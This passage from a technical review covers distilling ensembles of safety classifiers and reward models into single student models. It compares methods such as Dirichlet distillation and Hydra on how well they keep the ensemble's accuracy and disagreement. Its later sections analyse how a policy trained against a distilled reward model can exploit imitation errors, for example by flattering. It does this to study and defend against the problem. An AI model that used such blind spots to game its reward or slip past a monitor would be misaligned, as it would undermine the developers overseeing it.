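where Z is a short list of random numbers that stays the same for one member across all inputs, and Φ(x) determines how strongly each number affects the score for x. With a single random number, B has μ = 2 and Φ = 2.28, C has μ = 3 and Φ = 2.28, and the difference between them is 1 whatever the value of Z. Such a student would suit reward models, whose members often differ by an offset that cancels out of every comparison. Park and colleagues report that the method outperformed earlier ones on standard prediction tasks, but didn't apply it to reward models.

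### Total, data and knowledge uncertainty

A safety classifier returns a probability, which already expresses some uncertainty. Suppose four classifiers each give one prompt a 50% chance of being harmful. For another prompt, two of them give 99% and two give 1%. The average is 50% for both prompts, even though every score is uncertain for the first and the scores for the second are confident but contradictory.

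Researchers separate the two cases using *entropy*, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. With two classes, entropy ranges from 0 bits, when one class is certain, to 1 bit, when both are equally likely.

- *Total uncertainty* is the entropy of the members' average prediction.
- *Data uncertainty* is the average of the members' separate entropies. It reflects ambiguity or noise in the cases themselves.
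- *Knowledge uncertainty* is total uncertainty minus data uncertainty. It is zero when all the members give the same probabilities and grows as they diverge.

Both prompts have a total uncertainty of 1 bit. For the first, all of it is data uncertainty. For the second, about 0.08 bits is data uncertainty and about 0.92 bits is knowledge uncertainty. An operator might want to send the second prompt to a stronger model or a person, since one with better knowledge could probably settle it. A student trained on the ensemble's mean prediction returns 50% for both prompts, which preserves the total uncertainty but not the split between the two kinds.

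Knowledge uncertainty is a hopeful name, because the quantity measures only disagreement and so misses any error that all the members share.

### Ensemble Distribution Distillation

In *Ensemble Distribution Distillation*, Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales (2019) trained a single classifier to reproduce both the average and the spread of an ensemble's predictions. Their student outputs one positive number α for each class. These numbers are the parameters of a *Dirichlet distribution*, a probability distribution over sets of probabilities. The average probability of a class is its α divided by the sum of all the αs, and a larger sum means the ensemble members' predictions lie closer together.

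For a safety classifier with two classes, α values of 50 and 50 describe members whose probabilities cluster around 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.05. α values of 0.5 and 0.5 give the same average but a standard deviation of 0.35, with many members' probabilities close to 0 or 1. The student can calculate all three kinds of uncertainty from these α values in a single pass.

Training makes the members' actual predictions as probable as possible under the student's Dirichlet distribution. If member j gives class c the probability pⱼc, the loss for one input is

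−log Γ(α₀) + Σ_c log Γ(α_c) − Σ_c (α_c − 1) × (average over members of log pⱼc)

where α₀ is the sum of the α values and Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. Malinin and his colleagues found this hard to optimise at first, because confident members put nearly all their probability on one class while an untrained student's distribution is centred on an even split. They raised the temperature of both at the start, which brought them closer together, and lowered it to 1 as training went on.

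The tests used ensembles of 100 image classifiers. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories, a single network misclassified 30.4% of images, the ensemble 26.3%, a student trained to copy the ensemble's mean prediction 28.0%, and a Dirichlet student 27.9%. Each student therefore kept roughly 60% of the ensemble's advantage over the single network.

The table below shows how well each model's uncertainty separated ordinary test images from unfamiliar ones when the unfamiliar ones came from LSUN, a collection of scenes. Each figure is the percentage chance that a random unfamiliar image receives a higher uncertainty than a random ordinary one, so 50 is no better than guessing. The figures use knowledge uncertainty for the ensemble and the Dirichlet students. They use total uncertainty for the other models, which can't separate knowledge uncertainty from the total.

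| Model | Trained for CIFAR-10 | Trained for CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 91.3 | 75.6 |
| Ensemble of 100 | 94.4 | 88.4 |
| Student of the mean | 89.0 | 73.8 |
| Student of the mean, with extra images | 88.6 | 80.6 |
| Dirichlet student | 92.2 | 83.8 |
| Dirichlet student, with extra images | 93.8 | 86.5 |

Without extra images, the student trained to copy the mean detected unfamiliar inputs less well than a single network trained without a teacher. On CIFAR-100, its retained share was −0.14, compared with 0.64 for the Dirichlet student, although the two students were equally accurate.

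The extra images came from the other CIFAR dataset, with the ensemble's predictions as targets. On CIFAR-100 they improved the student trained on the mean by 6.8 points, so the choice of transfer set can matter nearly as much as the choice of target. They didn't help that student on CIFAR-10. The mean wasn't always a bad target. In a third experiment, on TinyImageNet, the student trained on it did slightly better than a single network, though the ensemble itself had only a small advantage there.

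The Dirichlet student also consistently overestimated the ensemble's uncertainty on unfamiliar images, probably because the members' predictions formed shapes that a Dirichlet distribution can't represent, such as two separate clusters. This hardly affects detection, which depends only on ranking images by their uncertainty. But if a monitor subtracts a multiple of the predicted disagreement from a score, the penalty would be the wrong size.

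### Hydra

*Hydra* (Tran, Veeling and colleagues, 2020) gives the student a separate output for each ensemble member, which removes the need to choose a distribution. Most of the network is a shared *body* that processes the input once, followed by small *heads* that each learn to reproduce one member's predictions. The loss is the average of the KL divergences between each member and its own head, whereas ordinary distillation averages the members' predictions first and then measures one divergence.

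Tran and colleagues first train the student with a single head to match the average of the ensemble members. They then copy that head once for each remaining member and continue training until the heads have moved apart. Without the single-head step, the student sometimes failed to converge.

On CIFAR-10, an ensemble of 50 networks classified 92.3% of images correctly. Hydra, a student with one head for each network, reached 89.9%, compared with 89.3% for a student trained on the ensemble's mean prediction and 87.3% for a Dirichlet student. Hydra also came closest to the ensemble's predicted probabilities, but its heads barely disagreed with one another. Average knowledge uncertainty, which measures disagreement, was 0.1055 for the ensemble on the ordinary test images, 0.0280 for the Dirichlet student and 0.0074 for Hydra, or about 7% of the ensemble's value.

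On MNIST, a much easier collection of handwritten digits, the ensemble members almost never disagreed. Hydra matched them far better than the Dirichlet student, whose knowledge uncertainty was more than 10,000 times too high. On unfamiliar or distorted images, neither student was consistently closer to the ensemble. With rotated digits, Hydra's knowledge uncertainty differed from the ensemble's by 0.05 on average, against 0.29 for the Dirichlet student. With shifted CIFAR-10 images, the difference was 0.16 for Hydra and 0.13 for the Dirichlet student. Tran and colleagues don't report results for a single network trained on the original labels, so these results show how closely the students matched the ensemble but not how much of its advantage over a single network they kept.

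Separate heads also add computation and parameters. The CIFAR-10 version of Hydra needed 13% of the ensemble's computation and 29% of its parameters, while a student with one head needed 2% of each. With five members, the heads would add much less in absolute terms, but distillation would also save less.

Hydra also works for regression, where the target is a number, as it is for a reward model. Tran and colleagues tested it on nine small datasets, including one for predicting the strength of concrete. Hydra's predicted distributions fitted the test data better than an ordinary distilled student's on eight of them and were practically tied on the ninth. Lindqvist and colleagues' normal-distribution student was less accurate than its ensemble of ten on most of five similar datasets, by 7% for concrete strength and 20% for yacht resistance. Neither test involved text or anyone searching for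 high scores.

### Why disagreement gets lost

A student can learn the ensemble's disagreement only from inputs in the transfer set on which the members disagree. Large networks often fit their training data almost perfectly, so the members all give nearly the same confident answer on those inputs. Fathullah and Gales (2022), in *Self-Distribution Distillation*, could not use Ensemble Distribution Distillation with their network on CIFAR-100 because the network was so confident on the training images that distillation became unstable.

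They solved this by changing the teachers. While training each network, they added random noise just before its final layer to produce several different predictions, and taught the same network to output a Dirichlet distribution over them. They then distilled five such networks into one student. The student scored 86.4 at separating CIFAR-100 images from LSUN scenes by knowledge uncertainty, compared with 83.5 for its five teachers and 79.2 for a standard ensemble. The result is encouraging, but the teachers had been trained to express uncertainty before distillation, unlike members of ordinary ensembles.

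A simpler remedy is to build the transfer set from inputs that the members didn't train on. Malinin and colleagues note that members usually differ less on their training data than on held-out data. Park and colleagues also suggest held-out data, but their reason is that the transfer set should resemble the inputs the student will receive later. Reward models may also be less prone to overconfidence, because human preferences are noisy and hard to fit perfectly. In Eisenstein and colleagues' summarisation experiments, members with different pretraining often disagreed about the best response, so a student would have had plenty of disagreement to copy.

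Park and colleagues argue that smaller networks vary less from one another, so compressing each ensemble member into its own small student tends to shrink the differences between members. They also say Hydra is prone to bias because it treats each head's weights as fixed quantities to be fitted. Their own method treats the differences between members as random.

Training with the Dirichlet loss can fail when there are many classes. The loss contains the logarithm of each class's probability, which is large and negative for classes to which an ensemble member assigns almost no probability. Ryabinin, Malinin and Gales (2021) show in *Scaling Ensemble Distribution Distillation to Many Classes with Proxy Targets* that training then focuses on the unlikely classes rather than the likely ones. They couldn't get the original method to start converging with 1,000 image categories, or with a translation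 system that chooses among 40,000 word fragments.

The new target for each input was a Dirichlet distribution with the same average as the members' predictions and about the same overall spread. The student was trained to match it by minimizing the KL divergence measured from the student's distribution to the target. On ImageNet, the student's accuracy was 77.1%, compared with 75.9% for a single network and 79.0% for an ensemble of ten.

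For detecting unfamiliar inputs the results were uneven. ImageNet-O was the hardest of the four image collections they used:

- the ensemble's knowledge uncertainty scored 62.7
- the calculated Dirichlet targets scored 62.9
- the Dirichlet student scored 53.2
- a single network scored 50.7
- a student of the mean scored 48.4

Since the targets did as well as the ensemble, replacing the members' predictions with a Dirichlet distribution did not hurt performance here. Almost all of the drop in performance came from the student's failure to predict those targets on unfamiliar images. In translation, the student nearly matched the ensemble at spotting sentences with scrambled words (97.1 against 97.4), but fell well behind when the input was French instead of the expected English (60.1 against 73.6).

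A safety classifier that chooses between "safe" and "unsafe" doesn't have the problem of many classes, so it could use the original loss. Predicting disagreement on unfamiliar inputs would still be difficult.

### Language models, reward models and judges

Some recent work applies these methods to language models. Nemani and colleagues started with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that classified reviews, comments and questions by sentiment or topic. Their main ensemble was this model run with several differently worded prompts. They distilled it into a student of the same size, which answered 11 to 36 times faster, and report that students came close to their teachers in accuracy and uncertainty. Predicting the spread with Dirichlet outputs barely slowed the student compared with predicting ordinary probabilities. *Dist2ill* (2025) similarly trains a single language model to reproduce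 an average over many versions of a model's weights.

These experiments are the closest to a distilled safety classifier that copies the disagreement among an ensemble's members. They are still not a close match, because prompts to one model probably share more errors than separately trained classifiers do, and nobody tried to get a harmful comment past the student.

No published study appears to train a reward model, or a language model acting as a judge, to copy the distribution of an ensemble's scores. *RewardUQ* reviews methods for estimating a reward model's uncertainty, and distribution distillation is not among them. Most of these methods use ensembles, sometimes built as many small heads on one shared model, as in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), which uses ten. These heads learn directly from human preferences rather than from an ensemble. Other methods estimate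 uncertainty from the shape of a single model's loss, or train one model to output a mean and variance for each response.

A reward model that outputs a mean and variance resembles the two-output student described above, but it learns its variance from human preferences, so the variance mainly reflects noise or differences of opinion among people. *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025) trains judges to match the full distribution of human ratings, so the variance of their predictions has the same meaning. Five reward models can give very different scores to a response that people agree about, and a policy that exploits reward errors would benefit from such responses.

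Researchers who use disagreement between judges generally keep all the judges running. *Judging the Judges* (2026) describes RaRE, a training method in which several language models rate each response. RaRE weights each judge's rating by that judge's confidence, and can exclude from training the cases on which the judges disagree. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) combines the judges' full score distributions, using weights that vary by example. Compared with the strongest single judge, this improved the correlation with the reference scores in 12 of 16 combinations of judge and dataset, and by 0.04 on average across all 16. Both papers suggest that the spread of scores contains useful information, but neither tests whether a student can learn to predict that spread.

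### Predicted disagreement as a weak point

An ensemble's disagreement is the measured spread of its members' scores, such as the standard deviation across five models scoring the same response. A student predicts this spread with some imitation error, so rewarding a policy for low predicted disagreement encourages it to find responses for which the prediction is too low.

Suppose the members score a response at 6, 5, 4, 0 and 0. The mean is 3 and the standard deviation is about 2.5, so the ensemble's conservative score is about 0.5, well below response A's score of 2. A student that predicts the mean correctly but only a tenth of the spread scores the response at about 2.7, above A. Hydra's results on CIFAR-10 show that errors this large can occur even on ordinary test data, although they use a different measure of disagreement.

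The student's error in predicting the spread is likely to vary between inputs, so multiplying the penalty by a constant probably won't correct it. In an early experiment on an artificial dataset, Malinin and his colleagues found regions far from the training data where their student was confident and the ensemble was not. The data had only two dimensions, so they could see these gaps and fix them by adding points from those regions to the transfer set.

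A student trained directly on the conservative score still has this problem. Its single output can be wrong because of an error in either the mean or the disagreement, and the developer can't tell which. If the student outputs the two separately, the developer can at least run the full ensemble on a sample of the policy's highest-scoring responses and compare the predicted disagreement with the actual disagreement.

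All of the detection experiments used test images or sentences collected beforehand. A student that usually predicts more disagreement on unfamiliar inputs will do well on such a test even if it misses some of them, but best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning would favour the inputs it misses.

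## How the student behaves on inputs unlike its training data

Distillation trains the student to match the ensemble's scores only on the transfer set. On other inputs the student has to extrapolate, and two students that match the ensemble equally well on the transfer set can differ widely elsewhere.

An invented example shows how the ensemble's protection can disappear. Suppose five reward models score a response by its quality, a, and by how much it flatters the reader, f:

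score of member j = a + wⱼ × f

The ensemble members' training data contained no flattery, so f was always zero and each wⱼ kept its random starting value. If the five values are 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2, they average to zero, so the ensemble's mean score is a and a policy can't raise it by flattering.

A developer now distils the ensemble's mean on a transfer set that also contains no flattery. On that set, a student that computes a + w × f matches the ensemble exactly for any w, so its w also keeps a random starting value. If that value is 1.5, each unit of flattery adds 1.5 points. On flattering responses, the student behaves like a sixth member of the ensemble whose score is not averaged with the other five.

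Adding flattering responses to the transfer set would fix this, because the student would then learn that w should be zero. But the developer would have to include them before knowing that flattery was a weak point.

Another reason the members' own training data make a poor transfer set is that members usually agree on these inputs, so the average of five is hardly different from the output of one. In *Diversity Matters When Learning From Ensembles*, Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2021) found that the predictions of four image classifiers were nearly identical on training images and differed much more on test images.

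Stanton and colleagues found that agreement among the teachers can cancel the benefit of having several. At a temperature of 1, a student trained on three confident networks did no better than a student trained on one. At a temperature of 4, which magnifies the small probabilities on which the networks still differed, the student did benefit from the extra teachers. A reward model returns a single number, so developers can't use temperature this way when distilling one.

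### Fidelity and accuracy

Stanton and colleagues distinguish a student's accuracy on new data from its *fidelity*, which is how closely its predictions match the teacher's. Their main measure of fidelity is *agreement*, the percentage of test inputs on which student and teacher choose the same class. If both are right 80% of the time, their agreement could be from 60% to 100%, depending on how many mistakes they share. A student can therefore be as accurate as an ensemble without sharing its particular strengths and weaknesses.

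High agreement between a student and its teacher doesn't prove that the student has copied much, because any two good classifiers agree on most inputs. To allow for this, Stanton and colleagues distilled a second student in the same way from an unrelated teacher and measured how often it agreed with the first teacher. The first student's agreement with its own teacher is evidence of copying only if it exceeds that level.

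Distillation worked almost perfectly in an easy case. The teacher was a small network trained on 200 examples to classify handwritten digits, and it was about 85% accurate. With enough additional images in the transfer set, a student of the same design gave the same answer as the teacher on more than 99% of test images.

The results were much worse with a larger network and CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories. A student with the same architecture as its single teacher agreed with it on less than 80% of test images, even after the researchers added 50,000 synthetic images to the transfer set. The extra images raised agreement but lowered accuracy, because the student had started out more accurate than its teacher. When the teacher was an ensemble of three networks, agreement and accuracy rose together.

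With an ensemble of five models, a student trained by ordinary distillation at a temperature of 4 agreed with the ensemble 84.5% of the time. Of the many ways tried to vary the training images, blending pairs of images worked best, but agreement still reached only 86%. Students of an unrelated teacher often agreed with the ensemble almost as much, so most of this agreement probably came from the student and the ensemble both being good classifiers.

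The table shows results for two other tasks, judging whether film reviews are positive or negative and classifying photographs from ImageNet. All figures are percentages, and the last column gives the agreement between the ensemble and its student.

| Task | Single network | Student of one network | Ensemble of five | Student of the five | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 79.4 | 80.4 | 82.2 | 81.2 | 90.8 |
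| ImageNet | 74.8 | 75.3 | 76.7 | 75.6 | 88.4 |

The student distilled from five networks kept about 60% of the ensemble's accuracy advantage over a single network on film reviews, and about 40% on ImageNet. But more than half of each gain also appeared when the teacher was a single network, so that part didn't depend on having an ensemble. These percentages are rough estimates, partly because the ImageNet students were trained with slightly different settings from the single networks.

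Sorting reviews into two classes resembles a safety classifier's task, although these networks were far smaller than today's language models. The student's label differed from the ensemble's on about one in eleven ordinary reviews from the same source as the training data.

As the ensemble grew to twelve networks on CIFAR-100, its accuracy and the student's agreement with it kept rising, but the student's accuracy barely improved beyond four networks. The students with the highest fidelity were always the best *calibrated*, meaning their confidence most closely matched how often they were right, but they weren't always the most accurate.

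### Why students don't match their teachers

Stanton and colleagues think a student's small size is unlikely to be the main reason it fails to copy an ensemble, since students also failed to match single teachers of identical design. Doubling the student's depth raised its agreement with an ensemble by only two or three points, and changing to a different type of network made little difference.

To test whether the transfer set was at fault, they then trained ensembles on half of the CIFAR-100 training images and distilled them on the same half, the other half, or both. Students distilled on the other half matched the ensemble more closely but were less accurate than students distilled on the same half. Using both halves gave the best results, but agreement with the ensemble still reached only about 85%.

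Adding images of random noise or unrelated photographs of house numbers to the transfer set lowered both accuracy and agreement. A developer therefore can't assume that every kind of unfamiliar input will help the student generalise.

The main problem was optimisation. A more varied transfer set covers more of what the student needs to learn, but it is also harder to learn. With ordinary image variations, the student matched its teacher almost perfectly on the transfer set. When the researchers added 50,000 synthetic images, agreement on the transfer set fell to 95%. Rotating images, flipping them vertically or changing their colours lowered it to between 80% and 90%, and doing all three lowered it to about 60% for a student of a single network. However, this student agreed with its teacher on test images more often than some students that had matched their transfer sets better.

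Longer training helped only a little. A smaller student reached 79% agreement with a teacher of the same architecture on the transfer set after 300 passes through the data, and 83.3% after 5,000. Perfect agreement was possible, because the student could have had the same weights as the teacher, but the student found that solution only when it started close enough to it. Starting weights that were 37.5% teacher and 62.5% random led to nearly 100% agreement, whereas with 25% teacher the student settled on a worse solution. Starting the student from the same random weights that the teacher had started from had no effect on agreement.

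An ensemble offers no equivalent starting point, because no single member's weights produce the ensemble's average output. Language-model monitors might still be easier to copy than these image classifiers, because the student and teachers can all start from one pretrained model, and fine-tuning may not move them far from it. The experiments trained image classifiers from random weights, so they don't show whether this is true.

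### What control students show

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2026), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, used stricter controls to find out how much a student learns from its teacher. They trained more than 4,000 models on images, sounds and text. Each distilled student had two kinds of control:

- A model that learned from the labels alone, seeing the data in a different order from the teacher.
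- A student that went through the whole distillation procedure with a fake teacher, which always gave every class the same probability.

The fake teacher contains no information about the inputs, so if its student improves as much as a real teacher's student, the improvement comes from softening the labels, which discourages overconfidence, rather than from anything the real teacher learned. Mason-Williams and colleagues counted knowledge as transferred only if the distilled student was significantly closer to the teacher than both controls on most of their measures.

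On TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 categories, the distilled student predicted a different class from its teacher on 15.1% of test images, and the control trained only on labels did so on 15.3%. The most accurate student had a fake teacher, so higher accuracy after distillation doesn't show that a student has learned anything from its teacher.

The gap grew when the researchers trained the teachers on heavily altered images. These teachers classified 84% of their training images correctly, compared with 99.98% for the others, and their predictions were less confident. The distilled student disagreed with its teacher on 13.6% of test images, while the closest control disagreed with that teacher on 19.5%. This fits Stanton and colleagues' finding that a student learns little from very confident predictions.

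Transfer was clearer in a small language model trained to predict the next character in Shakespeare's plays. The distilled student disagreed with its teacher on 18.2% of predictions, compared with 24.2% for the closest control. A student half as wide still showed some transfer, disagreeing on 21.4% of predictions, compared with 25.2% for the control.

When a student did learn from its teacher, its agreement with the teacher rose most on inputs the teacher got wrong. In the Shakespeare experiment, distillation raised agreement by up to 10 points on those inputs but by only about 2 points on inputs the teacher got right. Mason-Williams and colleagues consider this a safety concern.

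A control trained on the same labels already agrees with the teacher on most predictions that the teacher gets right, so distillation has little room to increase agreement there. Even a perfect copy of the teacher would show the same imbalance, so it doesn't necessarily mean that distillation favours errors. But the result confirms that faithful students copy mistakes too. The experiments used single teachers. With an ensemble, averaging would remove many of the members' separate mistakes from the student's training targets, leaving mainly the ones they share.

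### Distilling on inputs that make the teachers disagree

If the members agree on their training data, a developer can look for nearby inputs on which they don't. Nam and colleagues do this by changing the training images slightly. For each image x, they pick one teacher T at random and draw a random weight between −1 and 1 for each class. They then find the change in the pixels that most quickly increases the weighted sum of T's class probabilities, and move the image a tiny step that way:

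new image = x + η × g / ‖g‖, where g is the gradient of w · T(x)

Here w is the list of random weights, η is the step size, and dividing by ‖g‖, the length of the gradient, makes every step equally long. The same small change pushes the teachers' predictions in different directions, so they disagree much more on the new image. Random noise had no such effect. Training on the new images also teaches the student how each teacher's predictions change with the input, which it can't learn from the original images alone.

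The student has a separate subnetwork for each teacher, though these share most of their weights. Each subnetwork learns to match its own teacher on the new images, and the student averages their predictions. With four teachers, the student has about a quarter of the ensemble's parameters but must still run four times per image, so it uses more compute than the single-output monitor a developer would want.

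The next table gives the percentage of images classified correctly. The corrupted images are test images with added blur, fog, noise and similar damage.

| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 corrupted | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of four | 94.4 | 73.5 | 82.5 | 53.9 |
| Student's design, trained on labels | 93.4 | 70.4 | 80.3 | 52.4 |
| Student, ordinary images | 94.0 | 72.7 | 80.5 | 53.0 |
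| Student, changed images | 93.9 | 70.5 | 81.9 | 53.9 |

On CIFAR-100, the changed images raised the retained share of accuracy from about 0.1 to 0.7 on ordinary test images and from about 0.4 to 1 on corrupted ones. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, they lowered it from about 0.7 to almost zero. Nam and colleagues don't explain the difference.

Training the student on changed images improved its calibration on both datasets. *Calibration error* is the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, it was 9.6 points for the ensemble, 21.6 for the student trained on ordinary images, and 10.4 for the student trained on changed images. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, training on changed images reduced the student's error only from 19.6 points to 17.8, compared with 9.3 for the ensemble. The CIFAR-100 student trained on changed images was also almost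 as uncertain as the ensemble about photographs of house numbers, which belonged to none of its categories.

Inputs on which the ensemble's members disagree are useful for distillation only if the ensemble's scores on them are accurate. When Nam and colleagues changed the CIFAR-10 images to push a teacher towards wrong answers, the student's accuracy fell to 93.3%, below that of ordinary distillation. Adding known attacks to a monitor's transfer set would therefore help only if the ensemble handles those attacks well.

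In a follow-up, *Improving Ensemble Distillation With Weight Averaging and Diversifying Perturbation* (2022), Nam, Lee and colleagues produced a student that needs to run only once per input. They trained several subnetworks as before but kept their weights close together, then averaged the weights into a single network. They also changed the images so that the teachers disagreed while the student's subnetworks agreed, which reveals differences between the teachers that the student hasn't yet learned.

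With four teachers on CIFAR-100, this student reached 80.0% accuracy, compared with 79.1% for ordinary distillation and 81.4% for the ensemble. It took just over a quarter of the ensemble's time per image. On corrupted images its accuracy was 51.4%, slightly above the ensemble's 51.1% and above ordinary distillation's 48.8%. But its calibration error was 20.8 points, much worse than the ensemble's 11.4, though better than ordinary distillation's 34.1.

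A student can match an ensemble's accuracy under distribution shift and still be far too confident. Nam and colleagues' results on ordinary TinyImageNet images, which include a single-model baseline, show a similar gap. With one type of network, ordinary distillation kept 91% of the ensemble's accuracy advantage over a single model but only 6% of its calibration advantage. With another type, it kept 81% and 44%.

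Overconfidence matters for a safety classifier if the operator sends borderline cases to a person or a stronger model. An overconfident student gives many of its wrong verdicts a probability close to 0 or 1, so the operator doesn't send them for review.

Neither study tested text, where a developer can't change a word by a tiny amount as one can a pixel. A developer could instead sample many responses from different policies, score them with every ensemble member, and add those with the widest spread of scores to the transfer set. This would avoid the expense of human labeling, but it would find only the kinds of response that those policies write.

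### Whether one larger model can replace an ensemble

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) argue in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* that a single larger network can perform as well as an ensemble under distribution shift. If they are right, that is encouraging for anyone who wants to replace an ensemble with one model.

Earlier work found that when single networks are plotted by their accuracy on ordinary test images and on shifted ones, the points lie near a line. If having several members made an ensemble especially robust, it would do better on shifted images than this line predicts.

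Abe and colleagues compared ensembles of four networks with single networks, 137 trained on CIFAR-10 and 78 on ImageNet. They tested them on images unlike the training data, including newly collected test sets, pictures of the same categories from another source, and digitally corrupted images. Ensembles were more accurate than their members on these images, but only by as much as their higher accuracy on ordinary images predicted. The same was true of ensembles that combined different types of network.

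Abe and colleagues also examined whether disagreement between ensemble members is a useful sign that an image differs from the training data. Members do disagree more on shifted images, but each member is also less certain about those images on its own. When the researchers compared ordinary and shifted images on which the members had the same average uncertainty, the members disagreed about equally on both. Disagreement therefore added little information about the shift beyond the members' own uncertainty.

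In one comparison, an ensemble of four networks and a single wider network matched each other's average error on both ordinary and shifted images. They also improved on a small network for mostly the same images, with a correlation between their improvements of 0.81 on ordinary images and 0.76 on shifted ones.

These results suggest that a single model can, in principle, match an ensemble under this kind of shift. They don't show that a small distilled student will, because the network that matched the ensemble was larger than each member and learned from the original labels. Abe and colleagues add that training such a network isn't always straightforward, and that their findings may not apply to ensembles of weaker models.

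Size matters when the student is very small. Nam and colleagues distilled four large CIFAR-100 networks into a student with about 1% of their combined parameters. The student reached 76.0% accuracy, compared with 75.2% for the same design trained on labels and 82.5% for the ensemble, so it retained only 0.12 of the ensemble's accuracy advantage. Distillation transferred calibration more easily, reducing calibration error from 14.1 points to 2.7.

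It is also unclear whether distilled students follow the line that Abe and colleagues found. The two CIFAR-10 students in the table above had almost the same accuracy on ordinary images but differed by more than two points on corrupted ones. A developer who tested them only on ordinary images could not have told which would do better on corrupted ones.

The line is an even weaker guide once someone selects responses by their scores, because it describes average accuracy on images not chosen to fool a model. Models that are equally accurate on ordinary inputs can still differ widely in which response they rate best, as Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models did.

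## Optimising a policy against a distilled reward model

A policy trained against a distilled reward model can exploit both the mistakes the model copied from the ensemble and the errors it makes in imitating the ensemble. The larger the imitation errors are on the responses that optimisation favours, the less of the ensemble's protection the distilled model keeps.

### Adding imitation error to the ensemble's error

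Suppose the aggregate score is the mean. For one response to a prompt,

ensemble's score = q + b + ē

student's score = q + b + ē + d

where q is the response's true quality, b is the members' average offset for the prompt, ē is their average error on this response, and d is the student's imitation error. The variance that a search can exploit is then

student's variance = v + v_d + 2 × cov(ē, d)

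where v is the variance of ē and v_d is the variance of d. The covariance is positive if the student tends to exaggerate the ensemble's mistakes and negative if it tends to correct them. The student's variance takes the place of v in Afrin and Shihab's bound, √(2v ln n), on how far best-of-n selection overstates quality.

An imitation error that is the same for every response to a prompt doesn't change how the responses rank, so a developer should subtract each prompt's average imitation error before calculating v_d.

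For example, suppose an ensemble has five members whose errors each have variance 1, with an average correlation of 0.4, and the search covers 1,000 responses. The ensemble's error variance is then 0.4 + 0.6/5 = 0.52. The student is assumed to have an imitation variance of 0.1, and the baseline is a single member. The figures below are calculated from a bound using these invented variances, not measured.

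| Scorer | Error variance | Bound at n = 1,000 | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 1.00 | 3.72 | 0 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.52 | 2.68 | 1 |
| Student, imitation error uncorrelated with the ensemble's error | 0.62 | 2.93 | 0.76 |
| Student, correlation +0.5 | 0.85 | 3.42 | 0.28 |
| Student, correlation −0.5 | 0.39 | 2.33 | 1.34 |

Without correlation, the student loses all of its advantage when its imitation variance reaches 0.48, because its total variance then equals a single model's. With a correlation of +0.5, an imitation variance of only 0.1 removes most of the advantage.

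The bound is loose, so the share it gives could be wrong. A direct calculation avoids this problem but needs more assumptions. Suppose true quality also has variance 1 and an average of zero, and quality and errors are all independent and normally distributed. The highest-scoring of 1,000 responses then has an average true quality of 2.29 when scored by the single model, 2.63 by the ensemble and 2.55 by the uncorrelated student. The retained share is again 0.76.

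The share is the same for any n in both calculations, because n affects all three scorers by the same factor. Searching harder would therefore not reduce the student's relative advantage, provided its imitation error behaves the same way on every response the search can reach.

### Why the error can be larger on selected responses

Imitation errors may instead be rare and large. Suppose a student matches the ensemble exactly on 999 responses in 1,000 and overrates the remaining one by 6 points. Its imitation variance is only 0.036, so the formula above would give it a retained share of 0.91. But under the same normal assumptions, the best of 1,000 ordinary responses scores only about 4. An overrated response usually scores higher, so best-of-1,000 selection would return one for about 60% of prompts, and those responses would on average be no better than a random draw. A validation sample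 of 500 responses would probably contain no overrated responses.

The formula fails here because the bound assumes that errors have no heavier tails than a normal distribution. Without that assumption, the guarantee is much weaker. Best-of-n selection can't choose a response more than n times as often as the policy writes it, so the average squared imitation error on chosen responses is at most n times the average over all the policy's responses. To guarantee an average of at most 0.1 on chosen responses at n = 1,000, the student would need an average of 0.0001 over all the policy's responses.

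Reinforcement learning has no such cap. With a KL penalty of weight λ, the optimal policy scales each response's original probability in proportion to e^(score/λ). With λ = 1, responses that the student overrates by 6 points would grow from 0.1% of the policy's output to about 29%. With λ = 0.5, they would make up more than 99%.

Actual training may stop well short of that endpoint, since a policy can learn only from responses it has sampled. But it can approach a rare response in stages if weaker versions of it also earn extra reward. In the earlier flattery example, the student overrated a response by 1.5 points for each unit of flattery. As the policy flatters more, the imitation error keeps growing, while the error measured on a transfer set without flattery stays at zero.

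### When an imperfect copy could be better

In the last row of the table, the student protects better than its ensemble. With an imitation variance of 0.1, this happens if the correlation is below about −0.22.

Smoothing could produce such a correlation. Suppose the ensemble overrates one response by a point and underrates a very similar one by a point. A student that can't tell them apart gives both a score in between, which is closer to the truth. In the example, 0.40 of the ensemble's variance is shared error and 0.12 is remaining member-specific error. If the student smoothed away all of the 0.12 and copied everything else perfectly, its bound would be 2.35, compared with 2.68 for the ensemble.

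Smoothing helps only if it removes more error than real differences in quality. If a student multiplied every ensemble score by 0.8, its deviations from the ensemble would correlate negatively with the ensemble's error, yet it would rank all responses exactly as the ensemble did. A student that can't follow a proof might give the same score to a correct proof and a flawed one, even though the ensemble had told them apart.

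Mistakes with no pattern seem most likely to disappear. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) studied a similar question, with a policy as the learner and its grader as the teacher. In 814 reinforcement-learning runs, they trained language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned a reward of 1, a rejected answer 0, and "I don't know" 0.5.

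One of their graders was designed to make mistakes with no pattern. It accepted a wrong answer whenever a hash of the question and answer fell within a fixed 35% of possible values. After training, this grader accepted 83–85% of the policy's wrong answers on the training questions, so the policy had learned which wrong answers the grader would accept. On new questions it accepted 35–36%, the rate expected by chance. If reward models learn in the same way, a student might memorise the ensemble's patternless errors on the transfer set without extending them to new responses. It would still learn any regular bias, such as a preference for longer responses.

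The closest comparison between a student and its teachers is in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained reward models on preference labels largely from a group of language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each language model judged a pair of responses several times, and the researchers combined its answers before merging the results across models. They later compared the combined judges with their best reward model, which has 8 billion parameters.

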